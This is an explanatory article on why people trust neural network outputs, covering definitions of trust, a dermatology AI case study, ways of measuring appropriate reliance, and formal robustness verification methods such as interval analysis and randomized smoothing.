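# Why people trust a neural network's output: certification, explanation and calibrated reliance

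## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Networks now read medical images, score loan applications, help steer cars and write text. Most people who receive a network's output cannot check it, or could do so only by redoing the whole job, so they have to decide how far to rely on it. Researchers were studying such decisions long before today's networks existed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that users of early computer-based decision aids often accepted clearly wrong advice, while operators of other control systems ignored information they should have acted on.

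People commonly rely on a neural network because someone has certified that it works correctly or because someone can explain why it behaves as it does. Judging either reason requires some care with the word "trust". In everyday speech it can mean a person's attitude, the quality of the thing that person depends on, or the act of depending on it, and any of these can be present without the others.

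### Why an output does not show whether it is right

A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) works through a toy network with two inputs. If the inputs are 0 and 1, a neuron with weights 4 and 1 computes 4×0 + 1×1 = 1 and outputs 1. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights 0 and −2, computes −2 and outputs 0. The final layer has one neuron for each possible label, and the network outputs the label with the largest value. A network that classifies photographs does the same arithmetic with thousands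 of inputs and often millions of weights, which a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit a large set of labelled examples.

An inspector therefore learns very little from reading the code. It contains multiplication, addition and the ReLU, and would be the same if the network had learned nothing. The weights hold what the network learned, but a single neuron can rarely determine the result alone, so an inspector can't point to one line and call it a mistake. Engineers also check ordinary software against a specification, but Huang and colleagues observe that systems that learn from data mostly lack one. For example, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a melanoma, which is a large part of why people train networks to find melanomas.

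### A dermatologist and a skin image

Suppose a dermatologist opens a referral containing a photograph of a mole that a neural network has classified as melanoma. She did not build the network and cannot see how it reached that classification, but she has to decide what to do about the patient.

Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 suspicious lesions that a neural network called DERM assessed at a hospital department in the North West of England. For 353 of them, the researchers had both a DERM reading and a biopsy result. DERM flagged 95.3% of the cancers among these lesions, while the dermatologists' leading diagnosis caught 88.5%. But DERM correctly cleared only 21% of the harmless lesions, compared with 61% for the dermatologists. In the 318 biopsied cases where DERM's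 reading reached the clinic without another doctor's review, it named the exact condition 28.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists. These figures cover only lesions that worried a doctor enough to biopsy them, so they leave out any cancer that wasn't biopsied.

The low rate of exact diagnoses may reflect the aim of DERM's designers to miss as few cancers as possible, rather than a defect. Such a network might output "melanoma" for a lesion even when it assigns a 5% probability to melanoma and 95% to a harmless mole. The dermatologist sees only the label, and would interpret it differently if she knew those probabilities.

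### An attitude, a property and an act

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so trust is a willingness to take a risk, which is distinct from actually taking it. Mayer and colleagues had people in mind, and they limited the definition to parties who appear to act with a will of their own.

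Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. In their account, beliefs about the system lead to this attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to reliance, which is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

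The dermatologist might think poorly of the network and still use it every day because her hospital schedules all urgent appointments in an order based on its readings. Mayer and colleagues describe how people likewise cooperate with coworkers they do not trust when they have no alternative. Someone who looked only at the clinic's records would find complete reliance and might wrongly infer trust. Surveys have the opposite limitation. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), 24.6% of the Australian dermatologists who responded were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% were unwilling, but these figures do not show what either group would do with an actual reading.

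Trustworthiness is how well a system actually does what people trust it to do. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that some researchers instead use the word for the user's perception of the system. Only the first meaning can serve as a standard for trust, because if a system were trustworthy whenever its users perceived it that way, nobody could trust it too much.

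### Trust in what, and because of what

DERM leaves few cancers unflagged but is bad at naming conditions, which shows why it is not enough to ask whether a network deserves trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) address this by treating all trust in AI as trust that some contract will hold, where a contract is any stated or implied commitment about the system's behaviour. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to the contract if she believes it can keep it and accepts vulnerability to what the system does. If she perceives no risk, there is no trust, so Jacovi and colleagues dismiss experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on some trivial task.

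Jacovi and colleagues conclude that even when the contract is "the network is correct", trust in the network is really trust that the user has access to whatever separates its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. They imagine a classifier that does no better than chance on a two-way choice. Then someone discovers that it is usually right on one kind of case and usually wrong on another. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but a user who knows the pattern can now anticipate which outputs to accept.

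Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. Suppose the dermatologist trusts the network because its screen is elegant and responsive. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good screens and good networks, so the network may well read moles accurately. Her trust is still unwarranted, because she would trust a worse network just as much if it were behind the same screen.

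That thought experiment can also be run as a test. Experimenters measure users' trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The test is fair only if the user's evidence changes along with the model. A dermatologist who relies on a published accuracy figure has a good reason for her trust, but she would fail the test if the experimenters degraded the network without updating the figure. Jacovi and colleagues consider methods for detecting unwarranted trust underdeveloped.

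The same reasoning applies to distrust, which Jacovi and colleagues define as a belief that the contract may fail, as opposed to having no belief about it. A dermatologist who distrusts DERM's exact diagnoses because they are often wrong can still make good use of its warnings.

### Certification plus explanation

Huang and colleagues took their own idea of trustworthiness from the car and aircraft industries. Before a product goes into use, its manufacturer has to satisfy an authority, such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, that it meets a list of broad requirements for how it should behave. The buyer gets a manual that describes the behaviour to expect. If the product later does something unexpected, investigators can look for the cause and produce a formal report. Huang and colleagues class the approval as certification and both the manual and the investigation as explanation, and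 they propose the same practice for neural networks in a formula:

**Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation**

The plus sign means "and". Huang and colleagues say a user can trust a system if an authority has certified it and someone can explain anything it does well. This concerns the user's grounds for trust more than the system's capability. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, a network that nobody has ever examined could be entirely trustworthy, just as a sound bridge can carry traffic before anyone inspects it. The formula makes better sense as a proposal about what evidence could warrant a user's trust. Experiments can test whether users need both kinds of evidence and whether the two together are enough. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the formula covers only the user's confidence in the network and leaves out what users might contribute.

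The comparison with aircraft is loose, particularly for explanation. A manual describes an aircraft's normal behaviour, and in an investigation, experts study a single event after it has happened. For neural networks, "explanation" usually means an account, for the person affected, of why the network produced one particular output, such as the refusal of a loan. The dermatologist would want this account during the patient's appointment.

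### Seeing the reasoning and seeing the record

Jacovi and colleagues arrive at a similar division by asking what could cause warranted trust. The first cause they identify is intrinsic, meaning that the user can observe how the system reasons and that this matches her prior idea of good reasoning. They compare this to a doctor who cites respectable studies for her claims. An explanation produces such trust only if the user grasps the system's true reasoning and knows enough to recognise it as sound. Anyone can follow a small decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, but a layperson who follows one through a specialist diagnosis still cannot tell whether the questions are the right ones. The dermatologist knows enough to judge the reasoning but cannot see it, and her patient would be unable to see it or judge it.

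Trust is extrinsic when it comes from the system's observed behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with demanding examinations. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, a record of performance in actual use, or results on a set of test cases. In each case the user trusts the evaluation as well as the system. Test results support trust only if the test cases resemble the ones the user will meet, which may differ from the developers' data. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest, for example, that everyday clinical photographs were probably of lower quality than the images DERM's developers had trained it on.

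Explanation, then, is a route to intrinsic trust, and certification is a route to extrinsic trust. In their review, Lee and See use a third set of terms for much the same thing. They sort the information behind trust in automation into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether the present use fits that intent).

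| What the dermatologist has to go on | Cause of warranted trust | Type of information | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's accuracy on test images | Extrinsic | Performance | Certification |
| A regulator's approval | Extrinsic | Performance, on the regulator's authority | Certification |
| An account of what led to this reading | Intrinsic | Process | Explanation |
| A statement of what the network is for | Neither; it sets the contract | Purpose | Explanation, by way of the manual |

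The match is not perfect, because the same evidence can produce different kinds of trust in different people. If one dermatologist studies the network's explanations for a month and tells her colleagues that it reasons sensibly, her trust is intrinsic and theirs is extrinsic. A mathematical proof concerns the network's inner workings, but a clinician who cannot follow it relies on whoever checked it. Lee and See also stress that people infer one type of information from another, such as when they guess a system's methods from its results. Trust tends to be sturdier when it has several bases.

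### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named the two basic failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead operators to stop monitoring it or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. For a single output, over-reliance means accepting it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

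Lee and See give examples of both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit of automation.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare their target is. If 40 of 1,000 lesions are cancers, a network that flags 95% of cancers and 20% of harmless lesions will raise 38 true alarms and 192 false ones, so about five in six alarms are false. A dermatologist who learns from this to ignore the alarms will eventually dismiss a correct one.

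Lee and See attribute misuse and disuse to a mismatch between trust and capability, which they describe along three dimensions. Calibration is whether the level of trust corresponds to what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; a dermatologist who feels much the same about an excellent network and a mediocre one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the particular function and moment, so that it drops for a blurred photograph and recovers for a sharp one. A trusting disposition does not prevent appropriate trust. In an experiment Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers.

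In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, then reconsidered after seeing a network's advice, some of it deliberately wrong. They relied on the advice both too little and too much. In the 1,384 cases where their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched only 139 times (10%). In the 569 cases where their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they switched 82 times. Under-reliance was the much larger problem, and the advice raised their average accuracy by only about one percentage point.

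Clinicians can gain far more than that. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), support from a network called PanDerm raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80% on a task with seven types of lesion. PanDerm alone scored 81%, so the clinicians nearly matched its accuracy with its help but did not exceed it. The two experiments used different tasks and participants, so comparing them cannot show what made the second group more receptive.

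## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

The experiments with dermatologists measured what clinicians did with a network's advice. Much of the research on AI-assisted decisions has instead asked people how far they trust the system, which is easier. But their answers can substitute for measures of behaviour only if trust and behaviour are correlated, and researchers who have measured both find that they are only weakly correlated.

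### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (*Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, 2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent. They had little trust in AI, which they thought made things up and was bad at mathematics, yet they used it heavily because it was available at 2 a.m. and wouldn't judge them. One student admitted to using it "way more than I probably should." The interviews show that low trust and high reliance can occur together, but eight are too few to estimate how often. The students also reported their own habits, which Pal and colleagues did not observe.

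*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour as well as reported trust. The study asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict, from the records of 15 students, who would graduate and who would drop out. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about four of the 15. Participants then completed a questionnaire about their trust in the AI. Their trust had a correlation of 0.25 with how often their decisions matched the AI's advice, which means it accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI than others, but they relied on it just as much.

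*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a closer link, with a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI and their tendency to follow its advice. That still leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would give only one level of trust for the whole system, but the benefit of advice depends on which outputs the user accepts.

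### Three views of what to count

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental studies, selected from 729 search results, that measure appropriate reliance through behaviour. Nearly everyone in the field agrees that people should follow right advice and reject wrong advice, but Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of how to score whether they do.

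Ten of the studies measure over-reliance and under-reliance by comparing the AI's advice with the user's final decision, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten take the appropriateness view. They also consider what the user would have decided without the AI, and count only the cases where the user and the AI initially disagreed. The remaining two take the dominance view and assess whether the AI's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful.

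Suppose a dermatologist thinks a melanoma is harmless, the network also classifies it as harmless, and she sends the patient home. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance, and the dominance view counts it as "detrimental reliance". The appropriateness view excludes the case because she would have made the same mistake without the network.

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They argue that when a user and an AI give the same answer, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They also think it matters ethically whether wrong advice caused a doctor's mistake or she would have made it anyway.

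The evidence behind all three views has the same weakness. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, often recruited online for tasks outside their expertise, and seven studies used a simulated AI. The measures may give different results for professionals with something at stake.

### One set of decisions, measured several ways

Suppose the dermatologist classifies 100 lesions as benign or malignant. For each one she gives a first answer, sees the network's answer and then gives a final answer. Her first answers are right for 55 lesions, and the network's are right for 70. She keeps her first answer when the two match and sometimes switches when they differ.

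| Who is right at first | Lesions | What she does | Final answers that are right | Final answers that match the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | Keeps her answer | 40 | 40 |
| Only the network | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Only the dermatologist | 15 | Keeps her answer in 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Neither | 15 | Keeps her answer | 0 | 15 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **70** | **88** |

Researchers can summarise these decisions with any of the following measures.

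| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of final answers that match the AI's | 88/100 | 88% |
| Switching | Share of initial disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer | 33/45 | 73% |
| Over-reliance rate | Share of wrong AI answers that the user accepts | 24/30 | 80% |
| Under-reliance rate | Share of right AI answers that the user rejects | 6/70 | 9% |
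| Relative AI reliance | Of the cases where only the AI was right at first, the share in which the user switches to its answer | 24/30 | 0.8 |
| Relative self-reliance | Of the cases where only the user was right at first, the share in which she keeps her answer | 6/15 | 0.4 |
| Final accuracy | Share of final answers that are right | 70/100 | 70% |

In 55 of the 88 cases where the dermatologist's answer matches the network's, she had already given the same answer, so 88% agreement does not by itself show that she is making good use of the network. Spillner and colleagues warn that people whose judgements happen to resemble the AI's will show high agreement whether or not they trust it.

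Agreement also doesn't show whether she switched in the right cases. She switched 33 times. Her final accuracy would have been 82% if those switches included all 30 cases where only the network was right, and 58% if they included all 15 cases where only she was right. Agreement would be 88% either way.

Final accuracy can mislead too. The dermatologist improved from 55% to 70%, but she could have scored 70% by accepting every output without looking at the lesions. If she had always chosen the right answer when she and the network disagreed, she would have reached 85%.

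Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which show where the dermatologist in the example goes wrong. She readily takes good advice but gives up her own right answer in nine of 15 cases. The dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested had the opposite pattern, with a relative AI reliance of 0.10 and a relative self-reliance of 0.86. Telling the dermatologist in the example to be more sceptical of the network might help her, but the same instruction would probably have made the tested dermatologists do worse.

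Papers can use the same name for measures that are calculated differently, so their rates may not be comparable. The over-reliance rate above divides by all wrong AI answers. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that counts only the cases where the user changed a right first answer to a wrong one, and divides by all initial disagreements between the user and the AI. By that formula, the dermatologist's over-reliance rate is 9/45, or 20%, instead of 80%.

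### Why one score is not enough

Schemmer and colleagues tested their two measures in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 39% in this group and 30% in the other, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was similar in the two groups (69% and 72%). Average trust was also similar, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in AI reliance.

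The two measures can also move in opposite directions, and a single average could hide both effects. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed important features. But people who saw examples also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, and the difference in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1 to 25 percentage points.

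Another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), shows that a combined score can rise without any improvement in judgement. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance, and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that when the AI is right more often than the people it advises, decisions can improve simply because people follow more of its advice.

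### Right in hindsight or reasonable at the time

All of these measures judge reliance by how each case turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues that it is the wrong standard. In its example, an AI predicts that two loan applicants with identical details will both repay, but one of them defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, a loan officer who followed both predictions relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although she could not have told the two cases apart.

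Fok and Weld propose strategy-graded reliance instead. By this definition, reliance is appropriate when the user follows the AI in cases where she should *expect* it to do better than she would. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer and follows the AI, she has acted sensibly, even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

These standards correspond to two goals that people often confuse. Appropriate reliance, as most experiments measure it, means recognizing whether each output is right and accepting or rejecting it accordingly. Calibrated reliance means relying on an output in proportion to its actual chance of being right. A user whose reliance is calibrated can still accept some wrong outputs.

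How much the two differ depends on what the user can know. Suppose nothing about the 45 lesions on which the dermatologist and the network disagree indicates who is right. The network is right on 30 of them, so her best policy is to follow it every time. She would then score 70%, with a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. No other policy has a higher expected score, even though a relative self-reliance of 0 looks bad.

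Suppose that 15 of the 45 photographs are blurred, and that the network is right in only three of those but in 27 of the 30 sharp ones. If the dermatologist knows that the network is less reliable on blurred photographs, she should follow it on the sharp ones and her own judgment on the blurred ones. This would raise her accuracy to 79%, with a relative AI reliance of 0.9 and a relative self-reliance of 0.8. She would still get six of the disagreements wrong, because she lacks the information she would need to avoid those errors and reach 85%.

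Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, and random ones, which they cannot. They accept that random errors make it impossible to score perfectly on both of their measures.

Fok and Weld list several kinds of information that could support a user's expectations. She can use past accuracy to decide whether to follow the AI in general, but a policy based only on that cannot be more accurate than the better of the two, the user or the AI. Features of the case can help her do better. An experienced photographer, for example, knows that automatic exposure often fails in snow and overrides it there. The output itself can also help. DERM misses few cancers but flags most harmless lesions, so a dermatologist has more reason to rely on it when it clears a lesion than when it flags one.

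Neither standard measures how good the final decisions are. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right, and they do the task themselves when it is wrong. Their reliance is equally good, but working alone Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so with the AI Avery reaches 82% accuracy and Blake 55%.

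Judging users by whether their decisions were reasonable seems fairer than judging them by whether the decisions were right, but it is harder. Researchers can easily count right and wrong decisions after an experiment, but to judge whether a decision was reasonable, they have to estimate how likely the person and the AI each were to be right, given what the person could see.

### Relying at the wrong rate and relying in the wrong cases

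*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to make that estimate. Conflicting evidence motivated the work. People who work with an AI often do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count the mistakes often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people rely on it too much.

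Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its answer differs from her own. The dermatologist's reliance level is 33/45, or 73%. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses between them accordingly. A person over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower.

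The calculation uses four scores. For the 100 lesions, assuming that the information available is enough to tell all the cases apart, they are:

- **Baseline: 70%.** The better of always following the AI and always following the person.
- **Benchmark: 85%.** The ideal decision-maker's score.
- **Same-rate benchmark: 82%.** The ideal decision-maker's score if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. With 33 switches, she uses 30 where the network is right and wastes three.
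- **Observed score: 70%.** What the dermatologist achieved.

The gap between the baseline and the benchmark, 15 percentage points here, is the most that she could gain by combining her answers with the network's. Guo and colleagues divide what she lost into two parts and express each as a share of that gap:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − same-rate benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline) = (85 − 82) / 15 = 0.2

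Discrimination loss = (same-rate benchmark − observed score) / (benchmark − baseline) = (82 − 70) / 15 = 0.8

The two losses add up to 1, so the dermatologist gained nothing over the baseline. The ideal decision-maker would switch in 30 of the 45 disagreements, or 67%, so she over-relies only slightly. Most of her loss comes from switching in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the network a little less would recover at most three points, while helping her recognise its mistakes could recover another 12.

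Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Discrimination loss was much larger. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help users spot where the AI is likely to fail, rather than adjust their overall trust in it.

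The framework can also identify experiments that had little chance of showing a benefit from collaboration. In Lai and Tan's (2019) study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering their answers, and the best policy was close to accepting all of the AI's answers.

The results depend on what the ideal decision-maker could know. If blur is the only clue to the network's mistakes, the benchmark for the 100 lesions drops from 85% to 79%, and the dermatologist could have gained nine points instead of 15. Researchers rarely know which clues exist. When every case is different, as with written reviews, treating the observed outcomes as knowable gives an upper bound on the benchmark, but reintroduces much of the hindsight that Fok and Weld object to. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound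 for their main results. They also calculated a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that it supported the same conclusions.

Discrimination loss can occur because a user misjudges when the AI is right or when she is right herself, and the framework does not separate these two causes. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that, in practice, an intervention that reduces one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

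### What one-step and two-step experiments can measure

The choice of measure depends on the experiment's design. In a one-step design, participants see the case and the AI's advice together and make one decision. In a two-step design, they decide alone first, then see the advice and decide again. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two-step designs and four used one-step designs, with some using both.

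If the dermatologist had classified the 100 lesions in a one-step experiment and made the same final decisions, the researchers would know that she accepted 64 of the network's 70 right answers and 24 of its 30 wrong ones. From these counts they could calculate agreement, final accuracy, and the traditional over-reliance and under-reliance rates. But they would not know that she would have made 15 of those 24 mistakes without the network, and that its advice changed her mind in only the other nine. They also could not calculate switching, relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, or use Guo and colleagues' method, because all of these require her answers from before the advice.

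A two-step design supplies those first answers, but the extra step may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions, people do not make a separate judgement before the AI's advice arrives. People may also anchor on their first answer and give the advice less weight than they otherwise would, although Spillner and colleagues found more over-reliance in their two-step group. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore suggest using two-step experiments to learn how people's judgement complements the AI's, and testing any finished system in its users' real workflow.

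Two-step measures also use only part of the data. For the 100 lesions, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance ignore the 55 cases where the dermatologist and the network agreed at first, and relative self-reliance uses only 15 of the rest. Experiments often have far fewer usable cases per person. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the AI answered only four questions wrong, and a participant could show self-reliance only on those she had first answered correctly. Such small numbers can support comparisons between large groups, but they are weak evidence about any one user.

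Both designs work best when each output is right or wrong and the user accepts or rejects it. But many people now use AI to produce text, and they can keep one paragraph, correct another and delete a third. Raees and Papangelis observe that such outputs often have no single right answer, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures of appropriate reliance for them.

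## What a certificate of correctness proves about a network

A dermatologist could rely on a network without judging each output if someone had proved beforehand that the network was correct. Testing cannot prove this, because each test checks one input and a photograph can vary in more ways than anyone could try. In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in some region.

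Researchers mostly prove a property that is weaker than correctness and doesn't require a mathematical specification of it. They almost never prove that a network is correct, because a verifier would need such a specification, and tasks such as recognising melanoma lack one.

### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an input x if every input within distance e of x gets the same label as x. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any one of the input's numbers. For a photograph, e = 2/255 means that each colour value of each pixel can change by at most two of the 255 steps between dark and bright. A person would see no difference, so the label should not change, whatever the right label is.

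Networks often lack local robustness. An attacker who can compute how the output responds to each pixel can combine many invisible changes that together change the label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a long cycle in which each defence stopped one kind of attack and then failed against the next. A proof of local robustness ends this cycle for changes up to size e, because it rules out every such attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

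### A proof on a small network

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that computes

h = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

score = h − 0.5

and outputs class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. At x = (0.6, 0.2), h is 1.0 and the score is 0.5, so the label is A. To find out whether nearby inputs get the same label, interval analysis runs the calculation on ranges instead of single numbers. The smallest possible value of 2·x1 − x2 combines the smallest x1 with the largest x2, and the largest value does the reverse.

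| Quantity | Range for e = 0.1 | Range for e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| h | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Score | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.1 |

With e = 0.1 the score is always positive, which proves that all the infinitely many inputs in the region get label A. With e = 0.2 the range includes negative scores, and the input (0.4, 0.4) is a real counterexample, with h = 0.4 and a score of −0.1. The range alone would not prove that the label can change, because a computed range can be wider than the true one. The lowest score in the region is 0.5 − 3e, so the network is robust at x for any e below one sixth.

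In larger networks, interval analysis often gives ranges that are too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate why with two inputs that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the next layer adds the results. The sum is 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval analysis bounds each intermediate value between −2 and 2 but does not track how they are related, so it gives a range of −4 to 4 for their sum. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 3, even though this is true. The excess width can grow with every layer.

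### Tighter bounds and branching

A method called CROWN reduces this problem by bounding each neuron above and below with linear formulas in the original inputs instead of with numbers. In the example above, x2 then cancels out and the range is exact.

ReLU is harder to handle because it bends at zero, so no single straight line fits it. If a neuron's sum can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends. When the sum is 0, this line allows an output of up to 0.75, although the true output is 0, and such errors add up. Researchers call CROWN and interval analysis incomplete because they sometimes end without an answer, though they never certify a false property.

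A complete solver always reaches an answer if it has enough time. It usually splits the problem at a neuron into two cases, one where the neuron's sum is positive and one where it is negative, because the ReLU is a straight line within each case. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Interval analysis gives each term a maximum of 1 and the total a maximum of 2. After a split at zero, one term is always 0 in each case, so the solver finds the true maximum of 1. The solver keeps splitting only the cases that its bounds cannot yet settle.

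Thirty undecided neurons can produce 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. The difficulty extends beyond this technique, because in 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

Their proof encodes logic puzzles, such as 3-SAT, as networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses like "a or b or not c", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network with one such neuron per clause, plus some that detect inputs other than 0 and 1, can signal when every clause holds. Proving that the signal never occurs amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

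NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many practical cases are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved all 100 of the competition's puzzles of this kind, which had up to 100 variables each.

### A guarantee from random noise

Bound propagation has to follow the calculation through every layer, whereas randomised smoothing only needs to run the network many times. The version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and outputs the label that the network gives most often.

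If someone alters the input slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the old one, so the share of votes for each label can change only by a limited amount. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and pB an upper bound on the probability for the runner-up. The leading label then stays the same for every input within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

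where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this gives R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

This radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image made of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.16 allows one number to go from 0 to 1. But if every number changes by the same amount, each can move by only 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

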